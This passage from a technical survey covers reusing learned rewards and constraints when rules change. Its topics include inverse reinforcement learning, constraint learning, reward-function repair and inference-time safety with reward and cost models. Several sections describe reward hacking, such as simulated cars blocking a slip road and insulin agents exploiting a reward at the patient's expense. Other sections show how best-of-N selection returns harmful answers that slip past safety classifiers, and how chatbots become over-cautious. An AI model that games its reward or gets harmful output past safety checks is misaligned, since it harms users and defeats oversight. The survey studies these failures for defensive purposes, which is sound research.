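The remedy is to restrict the candidates. Suppose the reward must be a weighted sum of chosen features, which form the columns of a matrix $\Phi$. Let $\Psi$ hold the cost functions of the rules, and let $E-\gamma P$ be the matrix whose columns generate all the possible deposits. The learner recovers the expert's reward exactly if

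$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\Phi,\;E-\gamma P,\;\Psi]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}\,[E-\gamma P,\;\Psi].$$

This condition means that no nonzero candidate reward can be a combination of deposits and rule costs. The two-action example can't satisfy it, because combining a constant with the cost of the short route can produce any pair of rewards.

The condition requires engineers to have information that the demonstrations don't contain. If they let the reward include a dislike of noise, and the rule also concerns noise, quiet driving could come from the couriers' preference or from the rule. Engineers have to assume beforehand that the couriers have no preference about noise, or at least none that looks like the rule. To check the condition, they also need to know the old dynamics and the rules' cost functions.

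Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a grid of 36 cells. Each move succeeded 90% of the time and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Two cells carried a reward of 0.5, and two rules each allowed the agent to spend at most 2% of its discounted time in a rectangle of cells. The rank condition held for a set of candidate rewards covering only the 20 border cells, but not for a set covering all 36.

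The learners then had to reproduce the expert's behaviour under the old limits and after a repeal. The table gives the total difference between how the learner and the expert divided their time among cells and moves. This difference can range from 0 to 2, and half of it is the share of time spent differently.

| Learner | Rewards allowed on | Old limits | Limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for the rules | Border cells | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 |
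| Accounts for the rules | All cells | 0.000002 | 0.02 |
| Ignores the rules | Border cells | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Ignores the rules | All cells | 0.009 | 0.28 |

The learner in the last row matched the expert almost perfectly under the old rules, but after the repeal it spent about 14% of its time differently, the worst result of the four. A good fit to the demonstrations is therefore little evidence that a learned reward can be reused after a rule is removed.

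The learner that accounted for the rules but failed the rank condition was only about 1% off after the repeal. Meeting the condition guarantees success, but failing it doesn't always cause a large error. In this case the algorithm happened to find a reward close to the true one, although the data did not guarantee this.

These learners saw the expert's exact behaviour, but in a second experiment they had between 10 and 10,000 recorded runs instead. The learner that accounted for the rules approached the expert's policy as the data grew, while the one that ignored them kept a fairly large error. More recordings help a learner copy the expert under the old rules, but a learner can't tell from them what the expert would have done without those rules.

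### Watching experts in different conditions

Observing the expert under different conditions does provide new information. If someone had also recorded the expert before the cap took effect, the short route would have appeared on 88% of those trips, and the learner would have inferred the correct gap of 2.

Rolland and colleagues work out when two experts are enough in the case without rules. The experts share one reward but have different dynamics or discount factors. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward that contains an unknown function $v$. Since the reward is the same, the two formulas must be equal:

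$$\alpha\log\pi_1+v_1-\gamma_1P_1v_1=\alpha\log\pi_2+v_2-\gamma_2P_2v_2.$$

Each state and action gives one such equation, so a grid with 100 squares and four moves gives 400 linear equations for the 200 unknown values in $v_1$ and $v_2$. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 199, which leaves one degree of freedom. The matrix had this rank on the researchers' grid when moves went astray with probability 0.2 for one expert and 0.4 for the other, and also when the experts differed only in their discount factor.

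Sometimes we cannot identify the true reward, however many experts we observe. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the experts cannot affect. The true reward could include a bonus for windy days, and their behaviour would not reveal it, because they receive the bonus whatever they do.

For the same reason, the bonus does no harm in a new environment if the weather there is equally independent of the agent. Rolland and colleagues therefore prove a milder condition for transfer, which is that observing a further expert in the new environment would add no information about the reward. On a windy grid with 400 states, the reward was never fully identifiable, but four experts who had experienced different winds were enough to train a good policy for any other wind.

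These results cover changes in dynamics and discounting, but not changes in rules. As a next step, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest combining experts who work under different constraints. For a city, that could mean keeping records of how couriers drove before each new rule took effect, or how they drove in neighbouring towns without that rule.

### Learning the rule instead of the reward

Sometimes a task is easy to specify but its rules are hard to list. A courier should arrive quickly, for example, but a good one also avoids certain streets for reasons nobody has written down. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) take the task reward as given and infer what the expert must have been avoiding.

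Their method alternates between two steps. It first trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible without breaking the constraint learned so far. It then compares the agent's behaviour with the expert's. If the agent takes a profitable shortcut the expert never used, a network learns to mark it as forbidden. An extra term in the training objective penalises forbidding more than is necessary to explain the expert's behaviour.

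In the transfer test, the expert was a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for moving away from its starting point. Moving backwards was easier, but a rule kept the robot from going more than three units in that direction. The researchers gave the learned constraint to two new agents, a point-shaped robot that had to move in a circle and the original robot with two legs disabled. Both performed as well as an expert that had been given the rule.

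Two rival methods also learned constraints from the expert. New agents using these constraints never broke the rule, but they earned even less reward than agents that weren't given the rule and whose attempts ended at the first violation. The constraints apparently forbade so much that the agents could hardly do their tasks. One of the rivals had matched the new method on the original robot, so the problem with its constraint appeared only after transfer to new agents.

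The rule was the same line in space for every robot. The new agents also had to train from scratch under the learned constraint, so reusing the rule still required retraining.

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, drop the assumption that the task reward is known. They infer one overall reward from the demonstrations and split it into a task part and a remainder. The task part may use only features the engineers choose, such as distance to the goal. The method picks the task reward that explains as much of the expert's behaviour as those features allow, and treats the remainder as the constraint. For a new task, the engineers replace the task part and keep the constraint, with a limit just loose enough to permit everything the expert did.

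The main test was carrying an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. After 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, the researchers tested the method with three kinds of object in 6,000 simulated settings, and it succeeded in up to 89.1% of them. Several other methods, including that of Anwar and colleagues, did about equally well when the start and goal resembled those in the demonstrations, but succeeded far less often with new objects.

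A separate test on a simple reaching task suggests why. The constraints learned by the competing methods were strongly correlated with the true task reward, so they still contained part of the old task. The correlation was close to zero for Jang and colleagues' method. A real robot arm also carried a T-shaped object after learning the constraint with a bar, though the researchers show only example runs.

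This separation depends on the engineers' choice of task features, much as exact recovery of a reward depends on the rank condition. If they had included the object's tilt among the task features, the method could have treated keeping the object level as part of the task. Each new setting again required training a new policy.

### Learned constraints that depend on the old dynamics

A learned constraint can also depend on the physical capabilities of the agent that demonstrated it. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish states in which an agent has already failed from those in which failure has become inevitable. For example, a car that has hit a tree has failed, while one travelling at high speed two metres from the tree has not failed yet but can no longer avoid the crash. Engineers call the set of both kinds of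 state the backward reachable tube.

Entering the tube leads to a crash, and the tube includes every crash, so an expert who avoids one also avoids the other. The best policies are therefore the same whether the rule forbids only crashes or the whole tube, and no one can tell from the demonstrations which rule the expert had in mind. Qadri and colleagues prove that a standard learning procedure, carried out exactly, returns the tube. The procedure marks everything that an agent without the rule would do and the expert would not, including driving too fast towards the tree.

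The size of the tube depends on how hard the robot can brake. A robot that heads straight for a wall at 6 metres per second and can slow down by 3 metres per second every second needs 6 metres to stop. A constraint learned from that robot therefore forbids being closer than 6 metres to the wall at that speed.

- With brakes twice as strong, a robot needs only 3 metres, and the learned constraint makes it more cautious than necessary.
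- On snow, where it can slow down by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 18 metres. The constraint still permits it to be 10 metres away at full speed, when a crash is already certain.

On the original robot, the larger forbidden zone can be an advantage, because a mistake shows up while the robot is still a few metres from the wall. For other robots, engineers would need the position of the wall itself to work out the new tube.

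The successful transfers between simulated robots were not very sensitive tests of this result, although they seem to conflict with it. For the point-shaped robot, Anwar and colleagues learned the constraint from positions alone, so it couldn't depend on speed. A new object on a tray does change when tilting becomes unavoidable, yet the method of Jang and colleagues still succeeded most of the time. The effect may therefore be small when the dynamics are similar. The proof also covers only strict prohibitions, which the expert never breaks, and not limits on an average.

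### Rewards that fail to train a new agent

Reusing a learned reward under a new rule means optimising it again, often by training a new agent from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that this can fail even when the task and rules stay the same.

Some researchers have studied rewards learned from comparisons instead of demonstrations, an approach developers also use for language models. A judge looks at two short recordings of an agent and says which is better. A network then learns a reward that tends to give the preferred recordings higher totals. Meanwhile, an agent trains on this reward, and its new attempts provide the next recordings. Researchers usually judge the reward by how well that agent performs.

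McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward and used it to train new agents. The task was to make HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, run fast, and a program with access to the true reward judged the comparisons. While the reward was being learned, the original agent trained for between one million and eight million steps, depending on the run, but the number of comparisons stayed the same. When the original agent trained for more steps, it ran better, but the new agents ran worse.

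The recordings may explain this. With eight million steps, nearly all the recordings showed an agent that already ran well. The reward network learned to tell good running from slightly better running, but had few examples of the clumsy movements a new agent begins with. With one million steps, the recordings covered good and bad running more evenly.

A second experiment used a grid of two rooms joined by a doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely left it, so the recordings contained little about the outer room, and the learned reward there was close to arbitrary. Some of the reward networks gave a high reward to a spot in the outer room, so new agents went there and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, these false peaks shrank, and every new agent did at least as well as the original one.

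Changing the rules can cause the same problem, because repealing a rule or adding a ban can send the robot onto roads the couriers never used. However, the experiments were small, and the effect of longer training was not clear on the grids.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, retested the problem with a different kind of learned reward. Their method starts from a human-written reward, which may have serious gaps. In one simulation, the written reward was the average speed of all vehicles near a motorway junction. The self-driving cars maximised it by blocking the slip road, so nobody could join the motorway and slow traffic.

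The method adds a learned correction to the written reward. A judge compares runs of the agent that optimises the current reward with runs of some other policy, which needn't be a good one. When the reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one, so the correction acts mainly as a penalty on the exploit and leaves the rest of the written reward alone. Across four simulations, the repaired rewards led to policies at least as good as those from every rival method, usually with fewer comparisons.

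To check for the failure that McKinney and colleagues had reported, the researchers trained new agents on the repaired rewards in three of the simulations: the motorway, lockdown policy in a pandemic, and insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. The new agents came close to the best possible performance in all three, whereas some of the earlier rewards had failed this test.

The researchers then trained the new agents for longer than they had trained agents during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved in the motorway and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task it eventually got worse, so the agents were apparently still finding ways to raise the learned reward at the patient's expense. The written reward in that task put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health, and the correction may not have covered every way of exploiting this.

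Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that it is probably best to train a new agent for as many steps as the repair used. An engineer who adds a rule may be unable to follow this advice, because an agent can need more steps to learn the task under the new rule than under the old ones.

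## Combining a reward model with a cost model while a language model answers

A language model can follow a new limit without changes to its weights if a program chooses among its answers. The program draws several answers to the same prompt, scores each for quality and for harm, and shows the user the one with the best combined score. An engineer can tighten or loosen the limit by changing how the program combines the two scores.

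A reward model supplies the score for quality. As with HalfCheetah, developers train it on comparisons, here of how helpful two answers are. A cost model learns from judgements about which answer is more harmful. In the usual formulation, which *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) sets out, judges find answer $y_1$ more harmful than $y_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2))}},$$

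where $c(x,y)$ is the cost of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Only the difference between the costs counts, so the comparisons would fit equally well if every answer to a prompt cost 5 more.

The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, writes the answers. The simplest way to choose among them is best-of-$N$ selection, which draws $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score.

### The best mix of answers

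Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues set out to keep the average cost below a limit $d$ in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). They start from the problem

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(x,y)\bigr]\le d.$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy departs from the reference model. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference model. Without this term, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring text, however strange. The temperature $\beta$ sets the term's weight.

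The whole answer counts as a single action here. No steps follow it, so its score can't become outdated the way the stored values around the banned door did.

For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the solution is to reweight the reference model's answers:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\bigl((r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta\bigr)}{Z_\lambda(x)},$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and substitute it into the penalised objective for any other policy $q$. The result is

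$$\mathbb{E}_q[r-\lambda c]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $q$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi_\lambda$, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the only optimal policy.

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain. The reference model is equally likely to give detailed instructions for using a caustic chemical (reward 2, cost 1) or to recommend a plunger (reward 1, cost 0). With $\beta=1$ and no penalty, the target distribution gives the chemical answer a probability of 73%. Limiting the average cost to 0.5 requires $\lambda=1$, which makes the two answers equally likely, and limiting it to 0.25 requires $\lambda\approx2.1$. The KL term gives each $\lambda$ a single best policy, which removes the ties that made the multiplier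 ambiguous for the delivery robot.

The limit still applies to an average, so a limit of 0.25 allows the chemical answer one time in four. A strict limit on every possible answer would be safer, but it is hard to enforce with neural networks.

### Searching for one number

The program doesn't know the right multiplier in advance. SFT-CoP estimated its multiplier from a library of stored policies, whereas Chittepu and colleagues find theirs by minimising a function of one variable:

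$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\log Z_\lambda(x)\bigr]+\lambda d.$$

The slope of $g$ is $d$ minus the average cost under $\pi_\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ never raises that average cost, so a computer can find the right $\lambda$ by bisection. If the average cost is already within the limit at $\lambda=0$, no penalty is necessary. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had earlier solved such a problem and then trained a language model on the result, a step that Chittepu and colleagues skip.

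The LARA method needs a calibration set, which in the paper was 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each from the reference model. After the reward and cost models score these answers, an engineer can use the same scores to compute the multiplier for any other limit. A new kind of rule needs a new cost model, unless the scoring model can take a written policy as input.

The researchers prove that the estimate approaches the correct multiplier as the calibration set grows, but the guarantee is very weak. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, and $\beta$ and the largest multiplier considered are both 1, the bound with 20 answers per prompt allows an error of about 345 in the average cost, even though the error can't exceed 2. Bringing that part of the bound below 1 would take more than two million answers per prompt.

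### Best-of-N and the exact solution

The multiplier is exact for the target distribution, but best-of-N doesn't generally sample from that distribution. Chittepu and colleagues nevertheless describe the multiplier as exact for methods that score whole answers, including best-of-N.

In the drain example, a limit of 0.6 gives $\lambda\approx0.59$ and a penalised score of about 1.41 for the chemical answer, compared with 1 for the plunger. The chemical answer almost always appears among the 20 samples, so best-of-20 almost always returns it, and the average cost is close to 1. With a limit of 0.25, best-of-20 almost never returns the chemical answer, which leaves most of the permitted cost unused.

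Soft best-of-N draws an answer at random from the $N$ candidates, with probabilities proportional to $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the method's output distribution and the target shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Ordinary best-of-N has no such guarantee at a fixed $N$.

Even so, ordinary best-of-20 kept to the limits when Chittepu and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model:

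| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5 | None works | |

One possible explanation is that $\beta$ is small, so the calibration formula puts nearly all its weight on the best of the 20 stored answers to each prompt. Searching for $\lambda$ would then be close to simulating best-of-20. This would also fit the researchers' advice to use at least as many answers in operation as in calibration.

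As the limit approaches −4.5, the multiplier becomes so large that quality has almost no effect on which answer the program chooses. No multiplier can reach a limit of −5, because the program can only choose among answers that the reference model writes.

### Guiding each word

A program can also steer the reference model while it writes. At each step, the program raises the probability of tokens (words or parts of words) that lead to a high penalised score. Matching the target distribution exactly would require averaging over every possible way to finish the answer, which isn't feasible, so Chittepu and colleagues call their multiplier a heuristic in this setting.

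They tested three ways to score an unfinished answer:

- ARGS applies a reward model that has only seen finished answers.
- PARGS trains a model on partial answers, assuming that the beginning of a better answer is also the better beginning.
- CD-Q learns to predict the score of the finished answer, so it uses a value function where the other two use a reward.

CD-Q did best of the three, but all three gave less helpful answers than the reference model did on its own, as measured by the researchers' evaluation reward model.

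Best-of-20 did better. On 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of questions that often invite harmful answers, LARA's multiplier of 0.6 gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't change the language model's weights. The answers were also more helpful than those from SafeDPO, which retrains the language model on comparisons, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which trains the language model against a reward model and a cost model, had the best balance overall.

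These scores came from evaluation models that other researchers had trained on closely related data, so the two sets of models may share errors. When GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, best-of-20 scored about the same with no penalty, with LARA's penalty and with a heavier one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge merging helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the evaluation models. But the same judge rated CD-Q's answers as more harmless as the penalty rose, which I think makes their explanation less convincing. The penalty's real effect on best-of-20 may be small.

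### When the prompts or the cost model change

LARA's multiplier depends on the mixture of prompts used for calibration. Suppose 20% of the calibration prompts resemble the drain question and the rest have only zero-cost answers. With a limit of 0.1 on the average cost, the program can give the chemical answer to half of the drain questions, so $\lambda$ is 1. If 60% of users' prompts resemble the drain question, the average cost will be 0.3, three times the limit.

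Chittepu and colleagues add a safety margin. They redraw the calibration prompts at random from the original set 10,000 times, recompute the multiplier each time, and use the 97.5th percentile. They offer no theory for this margin, which mainly guards against an unlucky sample. With 2,000 prompts in the drain example, it would raise $\lambda$ only to about 1.16, and the average cost would still be about 0.28. Recalibrating on recent user prompts would help more, and the search takes little computation.

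An error in the cost model is harder to notice. The search stops when the average estimated cost equals the limit $d$, so if the estimates are too high by $b$ on average, the program enforces a limit of $d-b$ on the true cost. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) describes a case in which a model was allowed to refuse at most 10% of legitimate requests, but the scoring model overestimated refusals by 16 percentage points. Even a refusal rate of zero would have violated the constraint, so its multiplier kept climbing although the true rate was about 2%. The resulting pressure against refusals also weakened a separate limit on harmful answers.

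Han corrected the estimates with a formula fitted to labelled answers, which changed their values but kept their order. The share of harmful answers to test prompts then fell from 7.6% to 4.8%. These results come from training, but LARA's search compares an average with a limit in the same way.

Choosing a cost limit is especially hard when the cost model was trained only on comparisons, because comparisons don't determine where zero lies. Chittepu and colleagues set limits of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, based on the cost scores of each model's ordinary answers. Neither number corresponds to a known share of harmful answers. An engineer who wants to permit harm in at most 1% of answers would have to label a sample of answers to find the right limit.

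The ranking can also be wrong. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) tested the Safe RLHF cost model on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and found that it misclassified most of them. A program that relies on such a model might penalise a good answer about how to kill a frozen computer process.

### Harmful answers that pass the safety check

Errors in a cost model are more serious when a program selects among answers, because the answer it selects isn't typical. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study a program that first rejects answers a learned safety model classifies as harmful, then returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. They define safety hacking as selecting an answer that passes the safety model's check but violates the true safety criterion.

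Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers are harmful, pass the check and also score higher on reward than any safe answer. The program returns a harmful answer whenever at least one of these is among the $N$ candidates, which has a probability of $1-0.99^N$:

| Number of answers | Chance of a harmful choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The safety model makes the same errors in every row. If the program chose at random among the answers that pass, the chance would stay near 1% no matter how many answers it drew.

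Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a harmful answer approaches 100% as more answers are drawn if, at high enough reward scores, harmful answers that pass the check become far more common than safe ones. This condition holds, for example, if the reward model's errors have bell-shaped tails and spread more widely for harmful answers than for safe ones, even if both models' average errors are arbitrarily small. Harmful answers don't have to outscore every possible safe answer. If one in a thousand answers is harmful but passes the check, and these answers have the highest reward, about 3,000 draws are enough for a 95% chance of returning one.

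In a simulation, the check rejected 60% of answers, 39% were safe, and 1% were harmful but passed. The harmful answers that passed were worth less than the safe ones, but the errors in their reward scores were five times as widely spread. The share of chosen answers that were harmful rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. When the errors were equally spread in both groups, that share fell to zero by 32 candidates.

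The effect was much smaller with real language models. The researchers drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with the safety model Llama Guard 3, and used another classifier, HarmBench, as the standard for harm. They ranked the remaining answers with one of two reward models, Beaver or Skywork:

| Reward model | Harmful, 1 candidate | Harmful, 256 candidates | No safe answer passed | Harmful answer outscored safe ones |
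|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns group the harmful choices from 256 candidates by cause. Both rows used the same candidates and filter, so the difference comes from the ranking. Beaver was trained to score helpfulness separately from harm, so it may reward an answer for complying with a harmful request. Skywork may already penalise such answers. Keeping harm out of the reward makes a rule easier to change or repeal, but leaves the safety check as the only protection.

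With ShieldGemma as the filter instead and Beaver's ranking, harmful choices rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. ShieldGemma rejected every candidate in 14% of cases when the model drew one answer and in 1% when it drew 256, so drawing more answers also turned some refusals into harmful replies. All these rates depend on HarmBench, which also makes mistakes, and they apply to deliberately harmful requests, which are rarer in ordinary use.

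### Remedies and their limits

Wachi and colleagues propose a more cautious way to choose among the passing answers. Their method clips extreme rewards, then picks at random, favouring answers with higher rewards but limiting how much this can raise any answer's chance of being chosen. In their simulation, the limit was a factor of five. Since 2.5% of the passing answers were harmful, at most 12.5% of the chosen answers could be harmful, however many answers the program drew. The observed rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%.

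The cap can't remove harmful answers that the filter let through, and it can discard useful information, because a good reward model helps to avoid such answers. With Skywork and 256 candidates, the cautious method chose harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection.

LARA subtracts a weighted cost instead of filtering, but it can favour the same errors because an answer receives no penalty if the cost model misses its harm. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this from a robot experiment. A program chose among possible movements by adding a predicted safety score to a score for progress on the task. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the simulator that made the predictions. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the number of unsafe movements predicted to be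 safe rose from 17 to 50 as the program considered more candidates.

Filtering first would not have prevented those choices. If a movement has the best combined score and appears perfectly safe, it also has the best task score of all the movements that appear safe, so a filter would select it too.

Changing the weights on the two scores raised safe completion for one group of tasks, in which the simulated arm responded too strongly. When the arm responded too weakly, the new weights made both safety and task completion worse across the test tasks.

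More candidates don't always do harm. Across all 60 robot tasks, going from one candidate to 75 reduced violations from 10.3% to 9.1% despite the faulty simulators, although an accurate simulator would have reduced them to 4.5%. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined public sets of language-model answers across several subjects and reward models. They found that drawing more answers eventually lowered the share of correct ones only in rare cases, all of which involved writing code. Those sets contained 32 answers per prompt and were scored for correctness, so we can learn little from them about rare harmful answers among hundreds of candidates.

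Gui and colleagues also help explain when drawing more answers can lower average quality. This never happens if the reward model's errors follow a bell curve and are equally spread for good and bad answers. It can happen if extreme errors are more common than a bell curve allows, or if the errors are largest for bad answers. Engineers can check for this by labelling the highest-scoring answers, because the reward model's accuracy on those answers matters far more here than its average accuracy.

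### Combining models instead of scores

Earlier methods combined several trained models. Rewarded Soups (2023) trains one copy of a language model for each objective and then averages the copies' weights, as *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) describes. An engineer can shift the balance from helpfulness towards harmlessness by changing the proportions in the average.

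Multi-objective decoding, from 2024, keeps the copies separate and combines their predictions for each next token. For whole answers, the mathematics is the same as LARA's. If one copy has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ and another to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-c/\beta}$, raising them to the powers $w$ and $1-w$ and multiplying gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\bigl((w\,r-(1-w)\,c)/\beta\bigr),$$

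which corresponds to a multiplier of $(1-w)/w$. Applying this one token at a time is again only an approximation.

Averaging weights has no such formula, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. If the copies differ too much, the average can perform poorly on every objective. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) describes Bone Soups, a 2025 successor that trains each copy on a mixture of the rewards to get closer to the best trade-offs.

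Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested averaging on helpfulness and harm with a seven-billion-parameter model. They had trained versions at several balances between the two objectives, and they averaged the two nearest to each new balance. Compared with a version trained directly for the new balance, the average was off by 1.11 points on helpfulness and 1.18 on harm. The nearest existing version was off by 1.06 and 2.32. But the average was far off on helpfulness when that objective had 90% of the weight, even though the neighbouring versions had 80% and 100%. Each version came from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

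Averaging two models can also do worse than picking one of them at random for each question. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes averaging a reward model for images with the model it was trained from. The averaged model understood images less accurately than a straight line between the two models' scores would predict, and random picking would have matched that line.

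## Giving a trained language model new rules as text or switchable modules

An engineer can also state a new rule for a language model in ordinary words, without collecting comparisons to train a new cost model. Suppose a games company uses a chatbot to write scenes. Its policy allows fights, blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. The company can apply this policy in three ways while the chatbot's own weights stay fixed:

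- An engineer puts the policy in the chatbot's input, ahead of the user's message.
- A separate model receives the policy along with each answer and judges whether the answer complies. A program then blocks bad answers or chooses better ones, as in best-of-N selection.
- An engineer trains a small module for each rule in advance and switches on the ones that apply. A module can be a few learned input tokens, an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or a steering signal, which changes the model's internal activations.

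Written rules can cover cases that nobody foresaw during training, whereas each module must be trained before its rule can take effect. A module's rule is easier to remove, because switching the module off restores the original model exactly. But switching off a module or checker cannot remove a rule that is already in the chatbot's weights. If the chatbot learned during training to refuse all violence, it won't write a fight scene even when a lenient checker would approve one.

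Jingyu Zhang and colleagues developed an early version of the written approach in *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024). They fine-tuned a language model to follow safety requirements given in its input, much as CCPO trained a control policy to accept different limits. Researchers still use the paper's test set, CoSApien, which contains five written policies for users such as a game developer, a public prosecutor and an Arab book publisher, with 40 prompts per policy.

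### A reward model that takes the policy as input

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained checker called CSRM, which takes a conversation, the chatbot's latest answer and a policy as input. The policy lists categories, such as violence or privacy, each with a plain-language guideline describing what is safe and unsafe. CSRM returns a label, "safe" or "unsafe", and a score between 0 and 1. Engineers can add, remove or rewrite categories without retraining CSRM.

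A checker trained on one fixed policy can learn to ignore the policy text and just recognise harmful content, so Jiang and colleagues varied the policy while keeping the conversations the same. For each conversation, a language model proposed one new category that the answer would violate and one that it wouldn't. For a story set in a bar, these might be a ban on alcohol and a ban on gambling. They then randomly dropped some of the original categories and added one, both or neither of the new ones. No human had to label the new examples, because an answer counted as unsafe if it violated any category on the resulting list. The same story could therefore be safe under one policy and unsafe under another.

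The researchers also varied how strict each guideline was. For violence, a language model might rank severed limbs as most severe, followed by dead bodies, fist fights and threats, and then write one guideline that forbids only severed limbs, another that also forbids dead bodies, and so on. But a guideline meant to be looser sometimes led a classifier to flag more answers.

To filter out the failures, the researchers kept a pair only if they were statistically confident that the strict guideline flagged more than 95% of the answers the lenient one flagged. Passing this test required at least 59 answers flagged by the lenient guideline, even if the strict one flagged them all. Two of the researchers then checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and found that 85% had the intended order.

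Training combined two objectives. One taught CSRM to give the correct label. The other compared its scores for the same answer under a strict and a lenient guideline. Let $s(p)$ be the logarithm of the odds that CSRM labels the answer safe under policy $p$. The second objective minimises

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(p_{\text{lenient}})-s(p_{\text{strict}})-m)}},$$

so it raises the score under the lenient guideline relative to the strict one. The formula in the paper has the two guidelines the other way round, which would teach CSRM that answers are safer under stricter rules. This is probably a misprint, because the trained model scores them in the right order.

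The margin $m$ sets how far apart the scores should be. A margin of zero worked best, probably because the filter established which guideline was stricter but not by how much.

### Results on policies it hadn't seen

Jiang and colleagues tested CSRM on CoSApien and on DynaBench, a set of conversations with custom rules. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that break a rule with the share of rule-breaking answers that the checker flags. A perfect score is 1.

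| Checker | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| CSRM | 0.946 | 0.758 |
| CSRM without the proposed categories | 0.815 | 0.692 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.859 | 0.664 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.869 | 0.382 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.840 | 0.131 |

CSRM was trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the third row shows that model's performance before the extra training. CSRM did better than the original model on CoSApien only when it used the proposed categories.

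However, CoSApien is a weak test of whether a checker applies the written policy. Llama Guard 3 is trained on a fixed list of harms and responds little to changes in the policy, yet it scored 0.840, so a checker can apparently do well there by recognising generally harmful content. DynaBench separates the checkers much better, but CSRM beat the original Llama model by only 0.024. Many of DynaBench's rules, such as a ban on emojis, also have little to do with safety, as Zhang, He and colleagues point out in *SafePyramid* (2026).

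Jiang and colleagues then used CSRM to train a chatbot, Mistral-7B, to follow each CoSApien policy. This changes the chatbot's weights, so only the reward model is reused without training. They compared CSRM with other reward models, including the original Llama model. With one training method, the chatbot trained with CSRM was about as safe as the one trained with the original Llama model, and slightly more helpful under four of the five policies.

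With the other method, CSRM produced the best combined score under every policy, but the gain came entirely from helpfulness. Compared with training on the Llama model's judgments, average helpfulness rose from about 3.6 to 4.8, while the average safety score fell from 0.90 to 0.81. Llama's judgments had made the chatbot too cautious, but a company mainly concerned with preventing violations might still prefer that version.

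### OpenAI's policy-reading classifier

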